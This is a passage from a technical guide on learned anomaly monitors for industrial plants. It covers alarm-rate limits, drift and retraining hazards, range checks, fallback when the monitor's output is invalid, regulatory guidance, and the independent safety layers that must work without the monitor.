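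Published limits exist for process plants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) first issued its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), includes changes from that update. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, publishes the guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

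The IChemE Safety Centre collected limits from the two standards and the third edition of the guide. These limits apply to everything shown on one operator's console in a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time with more alarms than the operator can handle | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
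| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (standards) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes reflects how long an operator needs to assess the situation, act and see the result. This is about 150 alarms a day, which the trade magazine Chemical Engineering calls likely to be acceptable. It calls about 300 a day the "maximum manageable".

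At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the 200 machines produce 288 false alarms a day, or two every ten minutes on average. These alone would bring one operator to the edge of the poor range, and the console also has to show every other alarm in the plant. If the plant gives the learned monitors 5% of the target, or about seven alarms a day, each monitor may raise only one false alarm per 40,000 scores. By the conformal bound, setting a threshold for that rate takes about 28 days of held-back healthy scores per machine, if those days are comparable with the ones that follow.

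Much of the model's output may not belong on the operator's console. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response, and NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) classes any alarm that requires no operator action as a nuisance. A high anomaly score often has no defined response because its cause is still unknown. The plant can send such scores to a maintenance engineer as a daily list and keep the console for faults that need action within minutes.

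The two destinations also suit different thresholds. If a bearing takes weeks to fail, a CUSUM can take ten hours to detect a rise of 1.2 °C, so the monitor can be sensitive to small faults and still raise few false alarms. A runaway pump needs a response within seconds, so its monitor has to raise the alarm after a few scores at most, and the threshold has to be high enough that the operator will still believe it.

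## Ageing equipment, changed conditions and retraining

An alarm threshold based on last year's healthy scores suits this year only if the healthy machine still behaves the same way. Often it doesn't, because parts wear, a new sensor may read half a degree higher than the old one, or a repair may change how well the machine cools. Such a lasting change in healthy behaviour is called drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) also lists the seasons as a cause of drift. A full year of training data can cover seasonal changes because they recur every year, but there are no earlier records of how a rebuilt cooling system behaves.

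*OML-AD* (2024) distinguishes real drift, where the same inputs now lead to a different output, from virtual drift, where only the inputs change. If new fans make the bearing run cooler at the same load and in the same weather, that is real drift, and the equation m(z) is now wrong. If the plant starts running at part load every night, that is virtual drift, and m(z) is still right as long as the training range included part load. Staff can spot virtual drift from the operating variables alone, but real drift appears only in the residual, where faults also appear.

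If a model stays fixed as a machine ages, the share of healthy readings outside its limit grows slowly at first, then faster. Suppose harmless wear warms the bearing by 1.2 °C a year and the limit on residuals stays at ±3.6 °C. The share outside the limit is 0.27% at the start, 2.3% after one year, 16% after two and 50% after three.

### The Hope Creek pumps, four years apart

Ifeanyi and Coble tested how well monitors trained in one year work in another. They used the clogged-screen samples from Hope Creek (7 from 2014 and 4 from 2018) and healthy ten-day samples (23 from 2014 and 18 from 2018), all with the same 69 signals. Conditions had changed between the two years. For example, one pump's winding temperature had clearly different distributions in the same season of each year.

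The study compared PCA, an autoencoder and a network that scores each sample by its distance from a learned centre, as Deep SVDD does. Each model's threshold was the 98th percentile of its scores on healthy validation samples. When the training and test samples came from the same year, all three models did very well. When both years were pooled, PCA misclassified one healthy and one faulty sample, while the two networks still did well.

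The 2014 models performed worse on the 2018 samples, and PCA did worst. The autoencoder accepted most of the healthy samples but missed most of the faults, so a change in conditions can cause missed faults as well as false alarms. The centre-distance model still ranked the samples correctly after four years, but the researchers had to change its alarm threshold before it separated healthy from faulty samples perfectly. A plant with no known faults from 2018 would have had to choose the new threshold using healthy samples alone.

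Four faults are too few to estimate a detection rate. A monitor that catches half of all clogged screens would still catch all four one time in sixteen. A monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would raise no alarm on the 18 healthy samples about one time in seven. The perfect separation between faulty and healthy scores is stronger evidence, because a score unrelated to clogging would rank four independent faulty samples above 18 healthy ones only once in 7,315 tries.

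The models may partly have detected the maintenance itself. Each faulty sample runs from five days before the recorded maintenance to five days after it, while the healthy samples contain no maintenance, and cleaning a screen may disturb the pump's readings more than the debris does. The samples also cannot show how early a monitor would have raised the alarm, since half of each faulty sample comes after the cleaning.

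### Ship motors that ran cooler after maintenance

*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) shows more directly how drift can hide a fault. The study used 162 motor-years of data from 45 propulsion motors on 15 ships, and a model that predicted winding temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. On several ships, the measured temperatures suddenly shifted. In one example, the average residual went from zero to around −7 °C and stayed there. Maintenance had caused the shifts by changing how the motors were cooled.

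An offset like that would hide the 6 °C bearing fault, because the residual during the fault would be −1 °C. The motor monitor raises alarms only for high temperatures, so the negative residuals would not trigger an alarm either.

Real overheating is rare, so the researchers added 1,000 simulated faults, modelled on one real case, to the recorded data. The real drifts all made the motors cooler. The researchers tested the monitor with these drifts, with the drifts reversed, and with the drifts removed. They compared the fixed model with a version that subtracts a running average of past residuals, and with an alarm set at 130 °C.

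| Healthy motors after the change | Monitor | False alarms | Missed faults out of 1,000 | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | Fixed model | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| Warmer | Model with correction | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |
| Unchanged | Fixed model | 13 | 66 | 49 minutes |
| Unchanged | Model with correction | 4 | 57 | 49 minutes |
| Cooler | Fixed model | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
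| Cooler | Model with correction | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| Any of the three | Alarm at 130 °C | 0 or 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |

In the cooler motors, the correction more than halved the missed faults. In the warmer ones, it removed nearly all the false alarms but increased the missed faults, probably because the uncorrected offset had worked like a lower threshold. The simple temperature alarm caught every fault, but typically only 15 minutes before failure. Tveten and Stakkeland note that nobody could have set it as low as 130 °C without detailed operating history. They suggest using it alongside the learned model, which would give the early warning.

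The correction leaves the prediction model unchanged and adjusts only one number, the offset b:

corrected residual = r − b

The calculation of b leaves out the most recent residuals so that b does not absorb a fault. The researchers recommend leaving out a period longer than any overheating fault could last. This works for the motors because their faults develop within hours, while a change counts as drift only if it lasts more than a day. It would not work for a bearing that takes most of a year to fail, because the calculation would have to leave out most of a year of data, and b could not correct for a new fan until long after it was installed.

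### A fault that retraining hides

According to Tveten and Stakkeland, retraining at regular intervals is arguably the most common way to deal with drift in practice. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) calls this blind retraining, as opposed to informed retraining, which starts only when a test detects drift. Either kind can use the full history or only a sliding window of recent data.

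Suppose a developing fault warms the bearing by 0.1 °C a week, and software refits the model every month to the last 13 weeks of data. The average reading in that window is six and a half weeks old, so straight after a refit the model's prediction is 0.65 °C below the current temperature. The gap grows to about 1.1 °C by the next refit, which brings it back to 0.65 °C. After a year the bearing is 5.2 °C too hot, but the average residual is near 1 °C and never reaches the 3.6 °C limit. With a model fitted once to the original healthy data, the average residual would reach the limit after 36 weeks.

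If the fault warms the bearing by v degrees a week, the window is W weeks long and R weeks pass between refits, the residual levels off at no more than

v(W/2 + R)

With a 13-week window and monthly refits, a fault has to warm the bearing by at least 0.33 °C a week for the average residual to reach the 3.6 °C limit. With a 52-week window, the residual from the slower fault would grow to about 3 °C, close enough to the limit for random variation to cause frequent alarms. With training on the full history, starting with one healthy year, the average residual would reach the limit after about 46 weeks. But a model trained on the full history also adapts slowly to harmless changes such as a repair, because a year later half its training data would still come from before the repair.

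With the 13-week window, random variation would still push about two of the faulty bearing's hourly readings over the limit each week, compared with one every two weeks for a healthy bearing. A CUSUM would respond to the steady 1 °C offset within a day or two, but it also responds to small model errors. Because each refit stops the offset from growing, staff would have no sign that the bearing was getting worse.

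### A frozen reference model

The plant can keep the original model unchanged and run it alongside the updated one. The updated model follows the machine's recent behaviour, so it can catch sudden faults without a false alarm for every small change since the original training. The original model shows how much the machine's behaviour has changed in total since then.

Comparing the two models' predictions can reveal a slow fault earlier than the frozen model's own alarm. The engineer uses both models to predict the bearing temperature at the same load and in the same weather, which removes most of the effect of changing use. Each prediction is based on thousands of readings, so random variation matters little and the limit on the difference can be tighter, say 2 °C. In the example, the difference exceeds 2 °C at the first refit after week 26, no later than week 31.

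This comparison can't distinguish a fault from harmless wear. If wear made a healthy bearing run 1.2 °C hotter each year, the difference would also pass 2 °C, after nearly two years. An alarm from the frozen model is therefore only a reason to inspect the bearing. The comparison is also reliable only within the frozen model's training range.

After a real change, such as new fans, the plant needs a new reference but should keep the old one. Suppose staff inspect a bearing each time its temperature rises 2 °C above the reference, find nothing and reset the reference. After three resets, the bearing is 6 °C hotter than when it was healthy, although each step was only 2 °C. Comparing each new reference with the first one would show the full rise. A fixed temperature limit adds protection because retraining does not change it.

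### Inspecting before retraining

Retraining treats the recent data as healthy, so someone should first check that the machine is healthy. *Anomaly Detection for Incident Response at Scale* (2024) describes a monitor with only a weak version of this check. It looks for drift every day and sends the customer a graph of the model before and after retraining. Retraining starts when the customer approves or a time limit runs out, even if nobody has looked at the graph. If a machine's failure could be dangerous, it would be safer to keep the old model until someone responds.

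The right response to drift depends on why the readings changed. On the wind-turbine platform in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021), experts see the difference between a turbine's actual and predicted power. They mark any period of drift and record its severity and likely cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor, maintenance or a limit on the turbine's power. A badly calibrated sensor needs recalibrating, and a model retrained on its readings would be wrong as soon as the sensor was fixed. A temporary power limit may not require a new model if the operating variables include the limit. The paper acknowledges that the labels depend on each expert's own criteria.

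A graph of residuals cannot show whether a bearing is healthy, even to an experienced reviewer. The check has to use other evidence, such as an oil sample, a vibration measurement or a look inside the machine. *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), from the European aviation regulator EASA, applies a similar principle to helicopter vibration monitors that take over part of the work of keeping an aircraft safe, for example by replacing a maintenance task. A manufacturer may argue for less demanding safety objectives for such a monitor if other checks, fully independent of it, offer at least one opportunity to detect the damage before failure. Two or more opportunities can justify a larger reduction.

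A plant can use the same reasoning to set the inspection interval for a bearing whose model it retrains. Suppose an inspection can reveal the damage once the bearing is 2 °C too hot, and the bearing fails when it is 8 °C too hot. If it warms by 0.1 °C a week, the plant has 60 weeks to find the damage. Inspecting every 60 weeks gives one chance to find it, and every 30 weeks gives two. If the fault could develop twice as fast, the plant would have to inspect twice as often.

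Inspection matters most right after a repair, when the old model no longer fits and there is little new data. If staff have fitted a bearing badly, a model trained on data from the following weeks will treat its extra heat as normal. An engineer can reduce this risk by estimating beforehand how much the repair should change the temperature. If new fans should cool the bearing by about 3 °C but it runs 2 °C warmer than before, staff should find out why before they accept a new reference.

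### Models that adapt during operation

Test-time adaptation continuously updates a monitor from the readings it is checking. A simple method, adaptive batch normalisation, rescales each new batch inside the network using the batch's own average and spread instead of those from training. If a fault has made every reading in the batch 6 °C too high, subtracting the batch average can remove the increase that would have revealed the fault.

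Most newer methods therefore choose which readings to learn from. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, warn that adapting a model indiscriminately makes it learn anomalies as normal. Their method trains the model to reconstruct readings it confidently scores as normal, and penalises it for reconstructing those it confidently scores as anomalous. The method had the best overall results on 15 tabular datasets with artificial shifts. But it would probably accept the slowly warming bearing's readings as normal, because their residual stays near 1 °C, less than one standard deviation from normal.

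*CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) also learns from some readings above the threshold, if they resemble healthy readings that scored high before deployment. It keeps the original autoencoder frozen and adapts only small modules at its input and output. On data from one computer server, the method raised the AUROC from 72% to 87%. When the researchers instead let the whole network adapt to the selected readings, the F1 score on data from a water-treatment plant was 0.22, compared with 0.62 for the full method.

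The selection still let in many anomalies. About 10% of the supposed false alarms in that server's data were real anomalies, as were about 25% of those in another server's data. In total, the method trained on 675 of the first server's 943 anomalous readings as if they were normal. Detection improved anyway, so some contamination is tolerable on average, but the model may miss a plant's one serious fault if it has learned to accept those readings as normal.

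Retraining only on healthy readings would not solve the problem either. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the labels in nine benchmark datasets to update autoencoders only on readings marked as normal, which no real plant could do. They tried 180 combinations of dataset, training settings and random starting values. Detection clearly improved in 90 of them, compared with 27 when the software chose low-scoring readings itself. The updates reduced the reconstruction error on the healthy readings they used in all 180 combinations, but detection got worse in 75. Such updates can also reduce the error on faulty readings.

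The results varied widely between datasets. With perfect selection, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by an average of 33 percentage points on a pump dataset and fell by 9 on movement data from people with Parkinson's disease. Because there were only nine datasets, the 95% interval for the share of cases without a clear gain is wide, from 19% to 81%. An adaptive method that worked on one machine may not work on the next.

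### Adapting only to the operating variables

Another approach keeps the monitored variables out of the adaptation altogether. Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, trained an autoencoder on a year of healthy data from one industrial pump and froze it. For each of four other pumps, they used a few months of healthy data to train a small network h that corrects the prediction using only operating variables w, such as speed and flow:

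x̂ = f(x, w) + h(w)

Here f is the frozen autoencoder and x holds the seal temperatures and pressures. h keeps adjusting to the current range of w during operation. An overheating seal does not directly affect the correction, because h never receives the seal's readings.

The four pumps had seven recorded seal faults. The method raised an alarm in the two weeks before all seven, the unadapted model before three, and adaptive batch normalisation before one. The false alarm rate fell from 15% to 2% on one pump but rose from zero to 7% on another, which was at a different site from the training pump. Two of the seven faults were on the second pump, and their detection is weaker evidence because a monitor that often raises false alarms may raise one in the two weeks before a fault by chance.

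In a follow-up with the same title, Sun and Fink (2025) tested the approach on two experimental facilities, one pumping water and air and the other water, air and oil. For an air leak, adaptive batch normalisation lowered the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.36, while their method raised it to 0.76. For diverted flow, adaptive batch normalisation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.51, and their method raised it to 0.69. No method did well on a blocked separator inlet in one of the steady-flow tests, where scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.41.

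Any model that relies on operating variables loses this protection if the fault affects those variables. Sun and colleagues include the pump's flow and shaft power among them, which is reasonable for detecting seal leaks but not for detecting a worn impeller.

Excluding the monitored variables also limits which healthy changes the method can follow. It can adjust when a pump runs at new speeds, but if new fans cool the bearing at the same speed and load, w does not change and the offset stays in the residual. A method that learned from the bearing's temperature could remove that offset, but it could also remove the 0.1 °C a week drift caused by a developing fault. Plant staff can find the date of the fan change in the maintenance log and inspect the bearing to judge whether it is healthy enough to justify a new reference.

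## What the monitor should do when the plant leaves the training range

When a plant reduces load, a bearing monitor trained only at full load gives a very high anomaly score. The bearing may be healthy but cooler than at full load, or it may have a fault, and the score alone does not show which. The nuclear plant's fan models had this problem when they flagged six periods of reduced power as well as four periods that preceded real failures.

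A low score outside the training range is no more reliable than a high one. The nearest-neighbour pump model would have given a residual of zero for a pump that drew four times the power it should. Staff therefore need to know not only the score but also whether the current conditions are within the training range.

### A separate check on the operating variables

A range check compares the current load, speed and weather with the training records and ignores monitored variables such as bearing temperature. One simple version counts similar records. If z is the current set of operating variables and zᵢ is the set in training record i, the check calculates

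n(z) = number of records in which every variable in zᵢ is within a chosen distance of its value in z

and accepts the monitor's result only if n(z) reaches a chosen minimum. An engineer might require 200 hourly records within 3 percentage points of the current load and 3 °C of the current outside temperature. At full load on a mild day, there may be 900 such records. On the hottest day of the year there may be only 15, so the check reports unfamiliar conditions even if the load and the temperature are each within their recorded limits. The engineer should also require the records to come from several different weeks, because hourly readings from a single hot week are much alike.

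A strict check for whether the plant has left the training range often leaves it without a result from the monitor, while a loose one allows false alarms. The engineer can decide how strict to make the check using only healthy data, for example by training a trial model without the records from below 97% load and measuring how quickly its residuals grow as the load falls below that level. The check should reject conditions in which healthy residuals often exceed the alarm threshold.

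If the load hovers around the edge of the training range, the monitor will switch on and off every few minutes. Separate limits prevent this, for example switching off below 94% load and back on above 96%. The range check should also cover the past few hours of load, because a bearing is still cool when the load has just returned to 100%.

For the cooling fans, checking reactor power would have excluded the six reduced-power windows and left at most 14 of the 20 alarms to investigate. The check would not have shown whether the fans were healthy during those windows.

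### When the fault itself moves the plant out of range

A range check can also hide a fault. For example, a compressor's control system may adjust the speed to keep the outlet pressure steady. The training records cover speeds from 90 to 100% of the rated value. When an internal seal starts to leak, the control system raises the speed from 96 to 98%, but the leak is still too small to trigger an alarm. By the time the leak is serious, the speed has reached 103%, so the check reports unfamiliar conditions and sets the monitor's alarm aside.

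The check fails here because the leak affects the speed, much as a worn impeller affects a pump's flow. The engineer can use the ordered output and the weather instead of the speed. In the training records, the same output in the same weather needed a speed of 96%, so a speed of 103% gives a residual of seven percentage points, which is a reason to raise an alarm.

This remedy fails if people respond to the fault. Operators who notice a hot bearing may order a lower load, which takes the plant out of range. A further safeguard is to require an explanation each time the plant leaves the training range, such as a planned load change, a start-up or unusual weather. If nobody can give one within an hour, staff should treat the departure as an alarm.

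A broken sensor can also make the check wrong. If the load sensor reads zero while the machine is running, the machine looks stopped and the check sets aside any alarm. If the sensor sticks at 98%, the check accepts the monitor's result even after the load has dropped. A second measurement, such as motor current, would reveal both failures.

### Five possible responses

The bearing at part load shows how the responses differ. It should run at 55 °C, but the learned monitor accepts only 67 to 73 °C. The plant also has a fixed alarm at 90 °C, and an engineer has a rough physics model that predicts the temperature at any load to within 8 °C.

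| Response at part load | Healthy, 55 °C | Fault adds 6 °C | Fault adds 15 °C | Fault adds 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the learned alarm on | False alarm | Alarm, as for a healthy bearing | Missed fault | Alarm |
| Switch the monitor off | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| Declare its output invalid | "No result" | "No result" | "No result" | "No result" |
| Hand over to the fixed limit | No alarm | Missed fault | Missed fault | Alarm |
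| Hand over to the physics model | No alarm | Missed fault | Alarm | Alarm |

If the learned alarm stays on outside the training range, it goes off when the bearing is healthy. It also misses the 15 °C fault, because that fault heats the bearing to its normal full-load temperature.

The monitor detects no faults whether it is switched off or declares its output invalid, but declaring the output invalid lets staff know that the machine is unmonitored. A screen with no alarms looks the same whether the machine is healthy or nobody is monitoring it, while a clear "no result" can prompt someone to measure the vibration by hand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors and their own senses.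 Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

The aviation regulator EASA takes a similar view of a voice interface that pilots might use to talk to an AI assistant. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls muting a degraded system "neither sufficient nor acceptable". It says the system should announce that it is suspending speech, offer another way to communicate and confirm that the alternative works.

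The fixed limit protects the machine, but it is least sensitive at low load. A fault must add 35 °C to reach 90 °C at part load, compared with 20 °C at full load. Engineers can set a lower limit for part load, but without records from that load they must rely on their knowledge of the machine.

The physics model does best in the table because it is roughly right at part load. If it left out an important effect, as the pump equation without static head did, its errors could exceed 8 °C and it would also raise false alarms. A physics model that is roughly right at every load is still useful alongside a more precise model that works at only one.

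The best choice for most plants is probably to declare the learned model's output invalid, keep the fixed limits on, and add a physics model where a good one exists. CISA advises owners to set thresholds in advance for falling back to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's performance drops too low. With a range check, owners can fall back earlier, before the monitor has made any visible errors.

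The return to normal monitoring also needs rules. The fan monitor judged residuals over ten-day windows. If software discards every window that contains unfamiliar conditions, a one-day power reduction leaves the plant without a usable window for about eleven days. Excluding only the affected hours from each window avoids most of this gap. A CUSUM should pause during unfamiliar conditions and keep its running total, because resetting it to zero would discard the evidence of a slowly growing fault.

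### What it costs to switch a monitor off

The nuclear plants switch learned monitors off when power drops. This prevents false alarms, but the software cannot detect anything until power returns. Farber and colleagues wanted an alternative because plants could run at reduced power for long periods.

Switching off the monitor at reduced power removes its early warning, but the operators still get alarms from the older fixed limits on single readings.

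For a slow fault, the loss is small. A bearing that warms by 0.1 °C a week gains less than 0.2 °C during a ten-day power reduction, and the monitor can detect the rise afterwards. Sudden faults matter more, and they may be more common when temperatures, pressures and flows are changing. If the monitor is off for a fraction f of the time, and faults start h times as often per hour during that time as in steady running, the share of faults that start while it is off is

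hf / (hf + 1 − f)

If the monitor is off 5% of the time, 5% of faults will start while it is off if the fault rate is the same then as when it is on, and 21% if the rate is five times as high. A plant that reduces power for eight hours every night would have its monitor off a third of the time, and with the same fivefold rate, 71% of faults would start while it was off. These ratios of fault rates are only illustrations. An owner can estimate the real ratio by sorting the plant's incident records by operating state and dividing the number of faults in each state by the hours spent in it.

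Some of the worst industrial accidents happened when the plant was not running steadily. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test at low power, and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, happened while staff were starting up a unit. Two cases cannot show how much riskier such periods are, and a learned monitor might not have prevented either accident, but they show that a monitor switched off outside steady running can be off during a plant's most dangerous hours. Operators who switch the monitor off should therefore add other safeguards for that period, such as extra inspection rounds or tighter fixed limits.

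### What official bodies ask of plants

Nuclear regulators have so far published principles and trial results on AI, but operators' binding duties come from older law. In Britain, operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, whatever technology they use. In the United States, reactor licensing rules apply whether or not a plant uses a learned monitor.

The joint principles of the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and by how much the system does without people (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024). A bearing monitor that sends an engineer a daily list ranks low on both scales, while a monitor that can shut down a reactor ranks high on both, because people may not have time to check its output.

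The regulators also suggest using conventional software to limit an AI system's inputs and outputs. A range check is one such limit on inputs. The regulators warn against moving a model to new conditions without examining the differences. Their example is a camera system that detects fires in one building and is then used for the same purpose in a room with safety equipment. For handovers between people and AI, they ask how anyone will recognise the need to step in, how the transfer will work and when the AI may take over again.

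The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant operators and developers together in a project called RegLab to examine a hypothetical monitor, like those in the fan study, that detects anomalies in live plant data. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants wanted data that represent the plant's operation, not just a large quantity of data. They also concluded that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough where safety is at stake.

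Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants proposed setting tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on, and checking its output against fixed rules or physics models. The exercise is good evidence of what regulators are likely to ask, but it did not test whether such boundaries work because the system was hypothetical.

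*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which describes a trial by the British regulator ONR, suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until staff understand the risks of a new AI system. For a learned monitor, that could mean keeping the old inspection schedule through the first full year. Both cases in the trial used AI to interpret images, so the advice applies to sensor monitoring only by analogy.

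*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* collects expert advice for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It lists condition monitoring with neural networks among the classic uses of machine learning in reactors. One section covers whether data are fit for their intended use, and the publication treats the agency's existing safety standards as limits on any new technology.

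Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the CISA guidance, which covers all critical infrastructure. It says it is vital for owners to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, and to compare its rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults. The guidance also says owners should add the system's new ways of failing, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing safety procedures.

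One of its examples, a fictional plan for predicting generator failures 30 days ahead, is less careful. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The plan does require reliable detection, but a missed failure would probably cost far more than an early replacement, so a plant that copies the example should add missed failures to the list.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, defines two domains for an AI-based system. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. The operational design domain is a more detailed version for the part that contains the learned model. Developers use the operational design domain to choose training data and to check incoming data during operation. For a bearing monitor trained at full load, it would be full load only, even though the machine's operational domain is much wider. Writing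 down both domains shows where the plant needs some other form of protection.

EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, to E. At first, EASA will not accept models trained on labelled examples at level A or B. It will accept models trained without labels only at level D, partly because methods for proving how well they perform on new data are less mature. Most normal-operation models learn without fault labels, so the stricter limit would probably apply to them. Before reusing a model elsewhere, a developer should assess whether the original and new operational design domains are compatible.

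Proving that the training data cover the operating domain is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes EASA's guidelines as requiring proof that no critical gaps remain. Dividing four operating variables into ten steps each gives 10,000 combinations, more than the 8,760 hourly readings in a year. Many combinations never occur in practice, but the engineer would have to show which ones. It also helps to check during operation whether the plant is still inside the domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) studies this for future air taxis.

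EASA's rules are still changing. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's binding AI Act, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants where the intended operational domain ends and what the system should not be used for.

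| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, joint principles | September 2024 | Neither requirements nor formal guidance |
| IAEA, technical report | September 2025 | Expert opinion, not a consensus of member states |
| EASA, proposed specifications (NPA 2025-07) | November 2025 | Proposal for regulatory material |
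| CISA and partners, principles | December 2025 | Voluntary advice |
| OECD NEA, first RegLab report | By April 2026 | Findings of an exercise |
| ONR, trial summary | April 2026 | Not a formal regulatory position |
| EASA, concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft, open for comments until 12 August 2026 |

### Protection that works without the monitor

Defence in depth means protecting a plant with several independent layers, so that no single failure leads to an accident. For a learned monitor, it means every function needed to prevent serious harm must still work when the monitor is silent, wrong or switched off.

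| Danger | Protection that must work without the learned monitor | What the monitor can add |
|---|---|---|
| A bearing overheats within minutes | Automatic shutdown at a fixed temperature | Possibly a slightly earlier warning |
| Pressure in a vessel rises too high | A relief valve that opens mechanically | Signs of the cause |
| A reactor exceeds its operating limits | The reactor protection system, which acts at fixed limits | Earlier signs of trouble |
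| A bearing wears out over months | Scheduled inspections | A reason to inspect sooner |

The layers must also be independent. Suppose the learned monitor misses 10% of dangerous faults and the automatic shutdown fails in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1% of cases. If both rely on one temperature sensor, and that sensor is broken in a further 2% of cases, the combined rate rises to about 2.1%. Giving the shutdown its own sensor would therefore improve safety far more than a better model would.

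In practice, nobody can justify the 10%. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. It is safest to assume that the monitor misses every dangerous fault, so the shutdown and the other layers must meet the safety target without it. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, which for an emergency shutdown is usually a fixed limit.

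It is safer to add a learned monitor alongside fixed limits than to replace them, because without those limits the plant would have no fallback outside the training range. CISA suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as an operator's processes mature. That shift makes sense for early warnings, where a learned model can catch faults that a fixed limit misses.

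A monitor can also weaken the other layers indirectly. The joint principles give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine could then stop unexpectedly more often, and each stop can shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems. Similarly, if a monitor can stop a machine by itself, each false alarm forces a shutdown and a restart, which take the plant out of the training range again.

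Operators are one of the layers too, but those who have relied on a good monitor for years may no longer be able to do without it. Both the nuclear regulators and CISA warn of this loss of skill or attention. Planned power reductions are a good time to practise, because the learned monitor has no valid output then and staff have to judge the machine from its raw readings.

The other layers matter most when a plant uses its monitor to justify running closer to its limits. According to Nuclear News, RegLab participants who considered this use stressed the need for diverse and redundant barriers. If an owner has allowed a higher bearing temperature or a longer inspection interval because of the monitor, the original limit or interval should apply again whenever the monitor has no valid result.
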